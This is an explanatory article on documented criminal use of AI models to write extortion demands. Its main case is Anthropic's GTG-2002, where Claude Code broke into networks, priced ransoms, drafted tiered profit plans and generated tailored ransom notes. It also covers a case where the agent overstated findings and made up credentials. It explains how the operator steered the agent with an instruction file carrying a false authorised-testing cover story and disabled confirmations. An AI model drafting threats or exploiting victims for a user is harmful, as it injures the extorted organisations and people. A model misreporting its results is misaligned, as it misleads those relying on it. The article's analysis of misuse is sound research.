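# Criminal use of AI models to write extortion and ransom demands: the documented cases

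## What an extortion demand contains, and who can see an AI model write one

Extortion means getting money or some other benefit from a person or organisation by threatening harm. An extortion demand is the message that makes the threat, and a ransom note is one form of it. Since 2025, AI developers and security firms have published accounts of criminals using AI models to write these messages, work out how much to ask for and script the threats. Most of the models are large language models, which write text and computer code on request and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

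Leverage is whatever the extortionist holds over the victim. In ransomware attacks, it was at first the victim's own files. The *#StopRansomware Guide* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes ransomware as malware that encrypts files to make them unusable, after which the attackers demand money to decrypt them. Criminals later began copying the files too and threatening to release them, which CISA calls "double extortion". Some now skip the encryption. Data extortion here means any demand for payment under threat of publishing or selling stolen data, whether or not the criminal has also encrypted the files.

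Extortion without encryption is becoming more common. *Out of the Crypt*, a report by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found encryption in 78% of the extortion cases Unit 42 saw in 2025, down from around 90% or more in each of the previous four years. Unit 42 also cites Google, which saw data theft and extortion rise from about 2% of incidents in 2020 to 15% in 2025. The two firms' percentages aren't comparable because they come from different caseloads, but they point to the same trend. A company whose files aren't locked can keep working, so the criminals have to rely on the message alone to persuade it to pay.

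Sextortion is extortion under threat of releasing sexual images, real or fabricated. According to the FBI, as summarised by Techlicious, it often begins when a scammer posing as a romantic interest persuades the victim to send nude pictures, then demands money or more pictures. In other cases the scammer has no pictures and is bluffing. The FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion reports in 2025, according to CyberScoop, and tallied losses of $122.5 million from extortion and $32.3 million from ransomware, counting only what victims reported.

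### The parts of a demand

Ransom notes followed a formula before language models wrote any. A note usually includes the state of the victim's files, the sum demanded, instructions for paying and, commonly, a threat of exposure. *CanCal* (2024), a paper on detecting ransomware, describes a detector that relies on notes being formulaic. It cuts a note into short fragments of text and compares them with fragments typical of known ransomware families.

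The *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, includes a fuller example. This simulated ransom note is modelled on those a criminal had Claude write after a data theft, with bracketed descriptions in place of specific details. The note has seven parts.

The demand opens with a claim of leverage. The senders say they have complete access to the company's systems and list what they took by category (banking credentials, defence contracts, employees' tax numbers, years of email). *Taming the Ransomware Threats* (2024) explains the long list through prospect theory, which holds that people making risky choices judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In this interpretation, the itemised list makes the loss vivid, and talk of leaks and business failure then moves the reference point until the ransom looks small by comparison. The paper's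 account does not measure how often these tactics work.

The senders offer proof of their claim. In the simulated note, this proof comes near the end and consists of a file inventory and an offer to send a sample. A sextortionist who is bluffing has to fake the proof or leave it out.

Anthropic's specimen note demands a six-figure sum in cryptocurrency, which it presents as a fraction of what the victim stands to lose. Attackers don't know what the data is worth to the victim, as *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021) points out, so to set the sum they can consult shareholder reports and valuations, along with any current accounts and business plans they find on the victim's network. Language models can read large numbers of such documents quickly.

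The demand also sets a deadline, which in the simulated note is a number of hours. A common variant doubles the price after seven days. Both leave the victim little time to work out what a leak would cost. Unit 42 describes extortionists also exploiting the four-day disclosure window of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the 72-hour reporting rule in European data protection law. These legal deadlines put pressure on a company to negotiate before it has finished its own assessment.

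Much of the simulated note describes the threatened consequences. It lists the kinds of recipient who would get the data, including export-control and tax agencies, competitors, customers and newspapers, and gives a timetable for escalation. Real groups sometimes also apply pressure outside the note. Unit 42 has seen one group flood victims' websites with traffic and leak information to the media, and another make false emergency calls that send armed police to employees' homes or workplaces.

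The demand also gives the victim a way to pay and make contact, typically a cryptocurrency wallet plus an anonymous email address or messaging account. Finally, the senders promise that, once paid, they will destroy the data, keep quiet and even supply a security assessment. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* treats the attacker's reliability as a key feature of any negotiation, since willingness to pay depends on the odds of getting the data back. A victim can try the key on encrypted files, but nobody outside the gang can confirm that every stolen copy is gone.

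### Where a demand letter becomes extortion

Lawyers' demand letters share several parts with extortion demands. They state a claim, ask for payment and warn of legal action. Shafir and Rosen (2015), in *The Fine Line Between Protected Demand Letters and Extortion*, describe these letters as a routine way to settle a dispute without a lawsuit, and report that California's appeal courts have struggled to say when sending one becomes a crime.

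Section 875(d) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a federal offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to send across state or national borders, "with intent to extort", a threat to injure someone's property or reputation or to accuse someone of a crime. Congress did not define "extort". In *United States v. Jackson*, a 1999 case about threats to the reputation of the entertainer Bill Cosby, a federal appeals court held that the section does not ban every such threat. For example, a customer with a faulty product may threaten to complain to a consumer agency if the manufacturer won't honour the warranty, and a private club may threaten to post the names of members who owe dues. The court considered a threat to reputation inherently wrongful if it has no connection to a plausible claim of right, such as a threat to reveal a sexual indiscretion unless the person pays, and it is no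 defence that the damaging information is true.

In England and Wales, blackmail under section 21 of the *Theft Act 1968* is an "unwarranted demand with menaces", punishable by up to fourteen years in prison. A demand with menaces is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both that there are reasonable grounds for the demand and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it.

The best-known American ruling on a lawyer's letter is the California Supreme Court's *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006). In January 2003 D. Dean Mauro, an Illinois lawyer, wrote to the dancer Michael Flatley on behalf of a woman who accused Flatley of rape, which Flatley denied. Mauro enclosed a draft lawsuit and medical records and gave Flatley until January 30 to settle. If Flatley didn't, Mauro warned, he would file the lawsuit, send press releases to a long list of broadcasters and newspapers, and report any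 violations of tax or immigration law to the authorities. Mauro later demanded a seven-figure sum by telephone. Flatley sued, and Mauro asked the courts to strike the suit, arguing that the letter was a protected settlement offer.

The court held that the letter and calls were criminal extortion as a matter of law, even though Mauro had "half-couched" the threats "in legalese". It called extortion a paradoxical crime because the threatened act may be legal until someone attaches a demand for money to it. In California even a genuine debt does not excuse a threat of this sort, whereas the federal court in *Jackson* thought a claim of right to the money was material. But the judges in Mauro's case limited their ruling to "specific and extreme circumstances". They wrote that rude or belligerent letters are not necessarily extortion, even when they contain threats to sue, report a crime or go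 public.

Later cases draw fine distinctions. The California Court of Appeal's *Flickinger v. Finwall* (2022) compares Mauro's letter with one from *Malin v. Singer* (2013), in which a lawyer accused a client's business partner of taking company money and spending it on sexual liaisons. The lawyer left the sexual partners' names blank in the draft lawsuit and promised to fill them in when filing it. The *Malin* court found no extortion as a matter of law.

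| | Anthropic's simulated ransom note | Mauro's letter and calls | The *Malin v. Singer* letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The senders hold stolen company data | The client alleges rape | The client alleges misuse of company money |
| Demand | Six figures in cryptocurrency | A seven-figure settlement | A resolution to the client's satisfaction |
| Deadline | A number of hours | About four weeks | Five business days |
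| Warning | Release to agencies, competitors and press | Lawsuit, publicity, reports to authorities | Lawsuit naming sexual partners |
| Support | File inventory, offer of a sample | Draft lawsuit, medical records | Draft lawsuit, photograph |
| Court's finding | None (a simulation) | Extortion | Not extortion as a matter of law |

The two lawyers' letters differed mostly in how the threat related to the dispute. Mauro threatened to go straight to the world's media and to report offences that had nothing to do with the client's injury. In the phone calls, he pressed for payment without discussing the claim. Presentation also counted a little. The Court of Appeal called Mauro's mix of fonts, capitals and underlining "reminiscent more of a Hollywood ransom note than professional correspondence".

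Judges disagree about whether a demand is extortion even when they have the whole record. In *Flickinger*, a homeowner's lawyer demanded $125,000 from a builder. The builder's lawyer replied that a lawsuit might lead Apple, the homeowner's employer, to investigate the homeowner's dealings with suppliers. The trial judge called that reply extortion, but the appeal court reversed because the warning was "reasonably connected" to the dispute. The same appeal judges doubted that the sexual details in *Malin* had met that standard. In another case, however, the California Court of Appeal found that a lawyer's emailed settlement demands had lost their protection "when considered in context".

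A note that lists stolen files and asks for bitcoin is almost certainly extortion. Threats over reputation, debts or alleged wrongdoing are harder to judge, because the text often lacks the facts needed to judge them: whether the money is owed, how the threat relates to the dispute, and what the sender believes. An AI model asked to draft or sharpen such a letter usually has only the user's word for these facts.

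### What each kind of evidence can see

Some of the cases involve a coding agent, an AI model that reads files, writes code and runs commands on a computer, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. A coding agent may load an instruction file, a text file of standing instructions, in each session (CLAUDE.md in Claude Code). The first safeguard against misuse of any model is refusal, in which the model itself declines a request. A classifier is a separate automated system that flags or blocks prohibited requests and answers. Account monitoring is a developer's review of behaviour across an account's sessions, and it can lead to a ban. Anthropic banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigators. Account monitoring does not cover an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run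 without the developer's supervision.

AI developers publish what they find in threat-intelligence reports, as do security firms that investigate attacks. A developer can see the prompts and the model's drafts, which are the most direct evidence that a model wrote a demand, but it rarely sees the payment. Anthropic's 2025 case study gives the sums the criminal demanded but doesn't state whether anyone paid. The ransom note it includes is a simulation, so readers see less than Anthropic did. Anthropic wrote that the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones, so nobody can work out from them how common the practice is. A developer can also misidentify the user. Several criminals in that report used stolen API keys, which let software call a model at the key owner's expense, so their traffic appeared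 under the owner's name.

Investigators of real attacks have the note, the site where the gang posts stolen data and sometimes the negotiation. They rarely have the prompts, which are on the criminal's computer or with the model's developer. Unless the attackers leave some prompts behind, investigators can only infer from the note's style that a model wrote it. Style is weak evidence because these notes are so formulaic that one copied from a human-written template would also have fluent English and all the standard parts.

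Experimenters can record both the prompts and the output. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) prints a note written by a model listed as GPT-20B. The note addresses a user called Jane, lists the bank statements, passport scan and prescription history supposedly held by the attacker, and asks for 0.75 bitcoin. The experiment shows that a model can produce such a note from a set of personal files. It involved no criminal and no paying victim, so it can't show that anyone does this for gain or that the result works better than a template. Tests in which a model itself blackmails someone examine what a model will do on its own initiative, rather than what it will write for a person who means to use it.

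## The 2025 case in which a coding agent wrote ransom notes for stolen data

In August 2025, Anthropic published one of the most detailed public accounts of a criminal using an AI model to write extortion demands. Anthropic calls the operation GTG-2002 and described it in the same report as the simulated ransom note discussed above. The criminal used Claude Code to break into organisations and copy their files, then had it work out what to threaten, how much to ask for and how to word the demand. Anthropic classed the case as "vibe hacking", a play on "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and having a model write the code.

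The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. A defence contractor and a financial institution also lost data. The operator picked targets opportunistically, using Claude Code to scan thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways through which staff log in from outside, for vulnerable ones. Claude Code then collected passwords and helped the operator move from machine to machine. An attacker who gets in this way may know little about the organisation. Before making a demand, the operator had to find out what the files contained, which of them would hurt the victim most and how much the victim could afford.

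Anthropic illustrates the extortion phase with three simulated documents: an analysis written after a break-in, a "profit plan" and a ransom note. They seem to describe three different victims. The analysis concerns a government financial institution, and the profit plan concerns an organisation with donors and an endowment, probably a non-profit. The note addresses a manufacturer with defence contracts. Readers therefore can't follow one victim from theft to demand, and the sequence below combines Anthropic's general description with examples that appear to come from separate attacks.

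### From stolen files to a price

Claude Code extracted thousands of individual records from several victims, including personal identifiers, addresses, financial details and medical records, and organised them so that the operator could make money from them. It also took technical documents covered by ITAR, the American rules on exporting defence technology. Someone has to read stolen files before a demand can list exactly what the criminal holds. Claude Code did much of this work, which would be slow for one person with several victims.

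The simulated analysis begins with a technical summary of the break-in and ends with the terms of a demand. It first lists the passwords and servers under the intruder's control, then eight things the access makes possible, including installing a permanent backdoor, destroying backups, encrypting the whole network, altering customer records and carrying out financial transactions. It then gives a short list of evidence that would prove the intruder's control. The closing negotiating advice names five pressure points: the victim's status as a government institution, the number of customers exposed, regulatory penalties, political ramifications and the risk to its operating licence. It also leaves spaces for an amount, a time limit and a guarantee to delete the data once the victim pays.

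The list of possible harms goes well beyond publishing data. Anthropic reports that the operator relied on threatening to expose data instead of encrypting victims' systems, so the more destructive items may have served mainly to show how much control the operator had.

Claude Code analysed the victim's stolen financial records to choose the sum. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic writes that the model calculated "optimal ransom amounts", but it publishes no formula and no example of a victim's finances beside the resulting demand. Budgets and cash balances show what an organisation can pay, but they reveal less about what it would pay to keep particular files private. According to *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation*, attackers lack this second figure. Anthropic would also need to know how victims responded to tell whether a sum was optimal, and it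 reports no payments.

Anthropic's figures for the largest demands differ slightly. It gives $500,000 as the top of the range when describing the notes, but in the key findings at the start of the case study it describes demands "occasionally exceeding" that amount, and in its shorter web summary it says they "sometimes" did. The notes added penalties in steps, which could explain the difference if the range covers only opening demands, but Anthropic doesn't address it. News outlets repeated one version or the other. The Japan Times gave the range as $75,000 to $500,000, while NBC News' *A hacker used AI to automate an 'unprecedented' cybercrime spree, Anthropic says* put the upper end at more than $500,000.

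### The profit plan

Claude Code also drew up an extortion strategy with several tiers for each victim. Some of these strategies were what Anthropic calls profit plans, which compared ways of making money from the same stolen data. The simulated plan first lists the organisation's finances (budget, cash, investments and endowment), its pay records and its donors, including how much they had given and how to reach them. It then gives a black-market value for the data and sets out four options.

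| Option in the simulated plan | Who would pay | Method | Figures attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct extortion | The organisation | Threats to disclose salaries, sell donor data and report the organisation to regulators | A cryptocurrency demand and an estimated chance of success |
| Data sale | Other criminals | Selling donor information, financial documents and the contact database | Prices for the data and a "guaranteed" revenue |
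| Individual targeting | Major donors | Threats to disclose their donations | A range per person and an estimated total |
| Layered approach | All of these | Extorting the organisation first, with data sales as a fallback and donors targeted at the same time | A maximum revenue |

The plan recommends starting with the organisation and moving to the other sources of money later. It includes a payment timeline, notes that a wallet is ready, and warns the operator to hurry because someone might detect the intrusion.

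The layered option matters most for the victim because an organisation that pays is buying the silence promised in the simulated ransom note, and a criminal who is threatening its donors at the same time has already broken that promise. The plan and the note seem to concern different victims, so they don't prove that the operator deceived any particular one. But Anthropic describes plans of this kind as part of the strategy for real victims, and they give victims less reason to believe the operator's promises to delete anything. Anthropic does not report whether the operator sold data or contacted individual donors, patients or employees.

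The estimates in such a plan may also be worthless. The case study doesn't explain how a model would know the probability that a given organisation pays, and offering data for sale to criminals guarantees no revenue until someone buys it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a related problem in a later operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic doesn't report the same problem in GTG-2002, but an extortionist has less reason to check, because an exaggerated inventory can still frighten a victim who has no quick way to tell what the intruder copied.

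Sorting stolen records, pricing them and deciding whom to approach first may help a criminal more than the malware does. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground. They argue that coding is a fairly marginal skill there, and that logistics, administration and business sense matter more to whether a criminal service succeeds.

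### The ransom note

Claude Code wrote the notes as HTML pages designed to look alarming. They contained exact financial figures, employee counts and threats based on the regulations of the victim's industry. Each victim got its own contact email address and a deadline of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that increased in steps. The notes appeared as part of the start-up process on victims' computers.

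That placement makes sense for extortion without encryption. Staff notice an attack when their computers are locked, but if the computers still work, they might overlook a text file in a folder. A page that appears at start-up is hard to miss, and it also shows the victim that the intruder could change how the machine runs.

The upper deadline matches the 72-hour reporting rule in European data protection law that Unit 42 has seen other extortionists exploit. Anthropic doesn't link the two, but the simulated analysis of the government institution lists a regional data protection regulation as a key concept, so data protection law did come up in the work Anthropic was illustrating.

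The simulated note to the defence manufacturer has the parts of a demand described earlier and adds details made possible by access to the victim's files.

The note claims leverage by naming the executives it addresses and grouping the stolen material under financial systems, government contracts, personnel records and intellectual property. Some items, such as quality control records with failure rates and the findings of regulatory inspections, would mean little to an outsider. A generic note could claim to hold "confidential data", but only someone who had read the files, or had a model read them, would know that a manufacturer might fear the release of its failure rates.

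The threatened consequences come in separate lists: who would receive the data, which laws the company might have broken and what damage would follow. The lists closely match the stolen material. Export-controlled documents would go to export control agencies, and the company would then face citations for export violations and lose defence contracts. The threats link employees' tax and home details to breaches of data protection statutes and lawsuits from the employees. Anthropic describes such threats as tailored to a sector. The non-profit and the government institution face different legal risks, so the threats in the documents about them differ too. The plan for extorting the non-profit relies on salaries and donors, and the analysis of the institution relies on its licence and political position.

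Some of these threats concern wrongdoing that the files might reveal, such as tax violations. Others concern the legal consequences the company could face for losing the export-controlled documents that the intruder copied.

The ransom amount comes directly after the predicted damage, which ends with the closure of the business. The note calls the demand non-negotiable, but that may be a bluff, because the simulated analysis for the government institution includes negotiating advice and the profit plan has fallback options. If the company doesn't pay, the note threatens to escalate on a timetable, from notifying regulators and exposing personal data to sending files to competitors and committing financial fraud. The threatened fraud goes further than data extortion because it would mean stealing from the company, presumably using the banking credentials and wire transfer access that the note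 claims.

The printed version has no wallet or contact address, although Anthropic reports that the real notes included contact emails.

It is unclear how closely the printed note follows a real one. Anthropic's full report captions it as a simulated note "generated by Claude after analyzing extracted files", while its web summary describes it as an illustration created by the company's threat intelligence team for research and demonstration. The headings in the simulated documents include "IMPORANT", "AMMOUNT" and "NEGOTION". Current language models seldom make such mistakes, which is weak evidence that people typed at least some of the text. If Anthropic reproduced the structure of the real notes faithfully, the printed one can show what kinds of content they contained, but it is no guide to the style of an AI-written note.

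### What the operator supplied and what the model decided

The operator set the criminal goal. In Anthropic's simulated summary of a session, the operator asks the model to breach a company using access details the operator provided, collect confidential records, find valuable targets inside the network and turn the access into money through digital currencies or black markets. The operator also asks for anonymous channels for the extortion and wants the model to act without hesitation and move on to the next victim when it finishes. An instruction file contained preferred attack methods, a scheme for ranking targets and a cover story about authorised security testing. The operator had disabled the confirmations that would have interrupted the work.

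According to Anthropic, the instruction file was only a guide, and Claude Code made "both tactical and strategic decisions" about how best to get into a network, which data to take and how to write the demands. It also worked out how much to demand and laid out the options for making money. But in the simulated analysis, the operator had narrowed the choice of data by specifically asking for financial systems and citizens' records, which are obvious sources of leverage.

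Anthropic calls the resulting demands "psychologically targeted". The examples draw on the organisation's budget, regulators and contracts, and on the people whose data it holds. The note names the executives it addresses, but none of the printed material uses a particular executive's fears, habits or private life.

Anthropic doesn't state whether the operator accepted the sums that Claude Code suggested, chose among the four options, or edited the notes before sending them. It says in one sentence that Claude generated the notes and in another that "the actor" created them on the compromised systems.

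Anthropic's public statements also differ on how independently the model acted. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Field (2025), in *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, Anthropic wrote that in this case "humans remained very much in the loop directing operations". The statements can both be true if Claude Code carried out work at every stage while a person told it what to do next, but the first probably leads readers to imagine a more independent agent. Each statement also suited the point Anthropic was making at the time, since in August it was presenting the case as a new stage in AI-assisted crime, and in November it was contrasting the case with the espionage campaign, in which it estimated that people contributed only 10 to 20% of the effort.

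The press coverage is less clear than Anthropic's report about how the ransoms were set. Field writes that the criminals estimated the data's value on the dark web and then made their demands. According to Anthropic's report, Claude set the ransoms based on the victims' finances, and the report's simulated plan also includes an estimate of the data's black-market value. Anthropic's account is closer to the evidence, but it leaves unclear how much a person adjusted the figures.

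### What outsiders can check

Very little of the case can be checked independently. NBC News reported that Anthropic declined to name any of the victims. The case study includes no wallet address, which other investigators could have used to look for payments because Bitcoin transactions are public. No arrest or criminal charge over GTG-2002 appears to have become public.

The number of organisations that received a demand is unknown. Anthropic's full report counted 17 organisations as "potentially" affected, while its web summary described them as organisations that the criminal "targeted". The advocacy group Public Citizen wrote in *AI-Powered Cybercrime Spree Shows Why Regulation Cannot Wait* that the hack had "extorted at least 17 companies". But not every target necessarily received a demand. The simulated analysis includes a list of abandoned targets, which suggests that the operator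 sometimes gave up on an organisation before making one. Public Citizen also described the stolen defence material as classified, whereas Anthropic described it as ITAR-controlled, which means that the law restricts its export but not necessarily that it is secret.

The dates are also unclear. In August 2025 Anthropic said the campaign had reached the 17 organisations in "just the last month". Klein told NBC News that the campaign lasted three months and appeared to be the work of one person outside the United States. Both can be true, since a three-month campaign could have reached all 17 organisations in its final month. In November, however, Anthropic dated its findings to June 2025, which is harder to reconcile with the August account. Anthropic writes that it banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. If it did so in June, the "last month" must be the last month of the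 campaign, not the month before the report came out.

The news coverage adds almost no independent evidence because it relies on Anthropic's publications and on interviews with Klein. Articles that repeat the $500,000 figure therefore all draw on the same source. Klein confirmed to Field that Anthropic had shared information about its cases with government agencies, so some authorities may know more than the public does.

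Commentators disagreed about how much the report disclosed. *Threat report*, on the German technology site heise online, praised the report for describing events that actually happened and for avoiding the vagueness of other AI companies' security reports. A reader commenting on Bruce Schneier's *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant* (2025) complained that the account was vague about what the agent had done, and suspected that Anthropic was overselling its agent. Schneier, a security technologist, called the case "scary" and a significant improvement on what was possible a few years earlier.

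Anthropic is specific about the kinds of document the operator obtained and what they contained, but it gives far fewer details that would let anyone else confirm the story. The University of Melbourne's article *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* criticised Anthropic for omitting indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders use to look for the same attack, from its account of the later espionage case. The GTG-2002 case study also omits them, although Anthropic shared such indicators privately with partners. In the same report, Anthropic's account of a British ransomware seller does include the address of the seller's dark web site and a contact email. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. It might have been cautious about identifying extortion victims, who have more to lose from exposure than a criminal seller does.

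Hughes and colleagues object more broadly that AI companies and security vendors generally don't release the data behind their reports, and that security providers have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. A striking case may show someone trying out a new tool without causing harm at scale. They searched underground forums themselves and found little evidence that generative AI had disrupted the technical side of cybercrime. However, they describe most "vibe hacking" cases as linked to nation states, and the example from Anthropic that they discuss is the espionage campaign, whereas GTG-2002 was after money. A study of forums could also miss an operator who worked alone and never posted about it.

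Anthropic's incentive to exaggerate is a good reason to discount its claims about "unprecedented" use and "optimal" ransoms, but a weaker reason to doubt that Claude wrote the demands. Anthropic had access to the sessions, and it was unflattering to admit that its product had drafted ransom notes for stolen medical and financial records. The claim is also technically modest, since summarising documents, comparing options and drafting a tailored letter are ordinary tasks for a language model. A criminal with stolen accounts would need no special skill to ask for them.

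The model's work extended unusually far into the attack in this case. The GTG-2002 operator used it to move through victims' networks before any demand went out. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) found that only 54 of the 832 banned accounts it analysed had used a model for this.

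## What other developer reports record, and how common demand-writing is

Anthropic said explicitly that Claude set the ransom amounts and generated the notes in GTG-2002. Its later extortion cases, and the OpenAI cases closest to extortion, are less clear. In some, a model helped criminals steal data before they extorted the victim, but the developer doesn't attribute the demand to the model. In others, it's unclear whether the model had any part in the extortion. People retelling either kind of case can easily turn it into another "AI-written ransom note."

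### Extortion after AI-assisted theft

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data in bulk and threatening to leak it unless the victim pays. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes several clusters of accounts, which it tracks together as GTG-50014, run by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. The operators used Claude to find exposed passwords and access tokens, break into companies and copy their databases. At one enterprise software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours.

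In one of the more serious break-ins, the operators copied over a terabyte of files from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national ID numbers. They put the material on a public website to press the company to pay. This goes further than the simulated ransom note, in which the senders offered to send a sample. Seeing its own files on a website gives a victim proof of the theft and a good idea of what will follow if it refuses to pay.

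Affiliates also targeted companies that supply software to other businesses. According to Anthropic, criminals who break into such a provider often threaten to leak or sell its customers' data as well as its own. One affiliate extracted data belonging to roughly 200 customers of a single provider. This gave the affiliate leverage over those customers without writing to any of them, although Anthropic doesn't state whether the provider received a demand.

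The operators claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Anthropic doesn't report whom they told, but if they told the company, the claim was a threat of physical disruption. One attacker also claimed to have collected bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. This attacker was apparently sending the same companies both lawful and unlawful requests for money.

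Anthropic does not state in its written account that Claude wrote a demand for GTG-50014. It lists "extortion over the stolen data" among the ways the operators made money, but does not describe what Claude did at that stage. It also writes that, across its recent cyber cases, people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning what they found into money. That general remark does not rule out that a person asked Claude for a draft.

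ShinyHunters may not have needed much help writing its demands. MITRE's *Financial Theft* (2023), an entry in a public database of attackers' methods that draws on reports from Google, the FBI and others, describes the group's members calling, texting or emailing employees of the victim organisation to ask for Bitcoin within 72 hours. A developer can't see a phone call, and a short, standard demand is quick to write by hand. But Anthropic found that operators often didn't understand the systems they had entered and relied on Claude to explore them and summarise the results. Someone who needs Claude to explain what they've stolen might well ask it to explain this to the victim too, though Anthropic doesn't report that anyone did.

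The evidence is thinner for GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking actor who had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. In one break-in, the actor copied roughly 26 gigabytes of data and, according to Anthropic, sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million through extortion "or from selling the data on darkweb forums". The lower sum is three times the $500,000 at the top of Anthropic's range for GTG-2002, but the GTG-50020 figures may partly reflect an asking price for other criminals. Anthropic reports no payment from extortion or a sale.

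Anthropic mentions that theft as background and doesn't say whether the actor used Claude in it. It describes AI agents probing targets, testing websites for weaknesses and compiling the results for the operator, but not drafting a demand or working out a price.

Anthropic presents GTG-50020 mainly as a warning about attacks on the AI industry. The actor went on to attack roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, and tried and failed to access an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic devotes only one sentence to the extortion attempt. It may therefore know more about the demand than it published, so the fact that it doesn't say Claude wrote the demand is only weak evidence that Claude didn't.

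Other cases in the same report involve leverage but no reported demand. A hacktivist tracked as GTG-50029 broke into European political organisations and placed an encrypted archive for each victim on a dark-web leak site. Ransomware gangs use such sites to press victims for payment, but Anthropic reports no request for money in this case.

In a China-based operation aimed at Uyghurs in Syria, Claude helped profile people who might be vulnerable because of financial stress or separation from their families. The actor picked out those with relatives still in Xinjiang, which Anthropic calls a form of leverage. Claude also drafted recruitment messages, and the actor offered some targets payment for information. Anthropic doesn't report any message threatening the relatives. Such a message would have been an extortion demand even if it didn't mention money, because extortion can also force someone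 to act.

### Fake law firms and invented fees

Scammers have used ChatGPT to imitate lawyers and officials, a tactic close to the false legal threat. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts, very likely run from Cambodia, that posed as at least six law firms and impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The scammers offered to recover money their targets had already lost to fraud.

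The messages drafted with ChatGPT included false claims that the "lawyers" worked under the supervision of the International Criminal Court. The scammers also used OpenAI's models to produce fake attorney registration records and bar association membership cards. They then asked the victim for a 15% service fee, a deposit or a consultation charge. Some of the ChatGPT drafts contained instructions for paying in cryptocurrency.

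This was fraud rather than extortion, because the victims paid in the hope of getting money back. OpenAI describes no threat to sue or expose them. The scammers created bogus confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking outside help, and an extortionist would also want the victim isolated. The scammers could easily have made the same invented lawyers demand payment of an invented debt, but the report describes a different crime.

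The scammers used ChatGPT most often for translation, which makes it harder to say who wrote a message. If a person composes a threat in Chinese and a model translates it into the English of an American lawyer, a developer could accurately describe the message as AI-generated even though the model had no part in deciding what to demand.

Another OpenAI case involves an actual payment letter, from a scam built around a fake dating service. The letter told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data-processing error, with a "bonus" to follow. (OpenAI converts the sum to $12,000, but at the exchange rates of the time it was closer to $1,200.) OpenAI says a scammer "shared" the letter with ChatGPT. The model may have written it earlier, or the scammer may have pasted it in for translation or another purpose.

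The same network had ChatGPT produce daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount to seek in the final payment. OpenAI writes that the scammers calculated these values themselves, so although the practice resembles setting a ransom, the model's role was smaller than the one Anthropic described in GTG-2002.

OpenAI divides scams into making contact, stirring up emotion and extracting money. Its examples of the second stage include frightening someone about "an alleged legal risk or unpaid bill". The scam it cites from its June 2025 report appealed to greed instead, with text messages that offered implausibly high returns for little work.

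Political intimidation is harder to classify, because a message that frightens a critic into silence can be an extortion demand. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who described a large campaign to silence critics, with tactics that included forging documents and impersonating American officials. According to OpenAI's summary, the user had ChatGPT edit status reports about the campaign, while the campaign itself used locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. If a model wrote the intimidating messages, it may well have been one whose output OpenAI couldn't see.

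| Case | What the developer attributes to its model | Was there extortion? | Who wrote the demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 (Anthropic) | Break-ins, sorting data, setting sums, generating notes | Yes | Claude, for the operator |
| GTG-50014 (Anthropic) | Finding credentials, break-ins, bulk theft | Yes | Not stated |
| GTG-50020 (Anthropic) | Probing and attacking targets; role in the 26-gigabyte theft unclear | Attempted, possibly alongside a sale | Not stated |
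| Fake law firms (OpenAI) | Drafting and translating messages, forging credentials | No, a recovery scam | ChatGPT drafted some payment instructions |
| Fake dating service (OpenAI) | Drafting and translating messages, daily reports | No threat reported | Unclear for the published letter |
| Campaign against critics (OpenAI) | Editing status reports | Intimidation, with no payment reported | Not stated |

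OpenAI warns that its main evidence in the scam cases is what the scammers typed, and it couldn't verify how much they took. The FBI and at least one law firm that the scammers impersonated issued public alerts about the recovery scam. These alerts are outside evidence that the scheme existed, but not of how the scammers used ChatGPT.

### Counting across 832 accounts

The closest thing to a count of how often criminals use a model to write demands comes from Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts. They summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques mentioned in each summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, the database that contains the ShinyHunters entry. This produced 13,873 observations.

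ATT&CK sorts techniques into 14 tactics, which correspond roughly to an attacker's aims at different points in an attack. Extortion falls under "impact", along with destroying data, encrypting files and knocking services offline. Impact accounted for about 390 of the study's observations, or 2.8%, so extortion accounted for at most that share.

But the 2.8% is a share of observations, not the share of criminals who used Claude at that stage. The average account has 16.7 observations, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques. These numbers are so close that an observation probably records whether an account used a technique at all, not how often. In that case, a criminal who had Claude write thirty ransom notes would add no more to the total than one who asked for a single note. Guru and colleagues don't state whether GTG-2002 is in the sample. If it is, all its notes together may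 have added only one observation per account.

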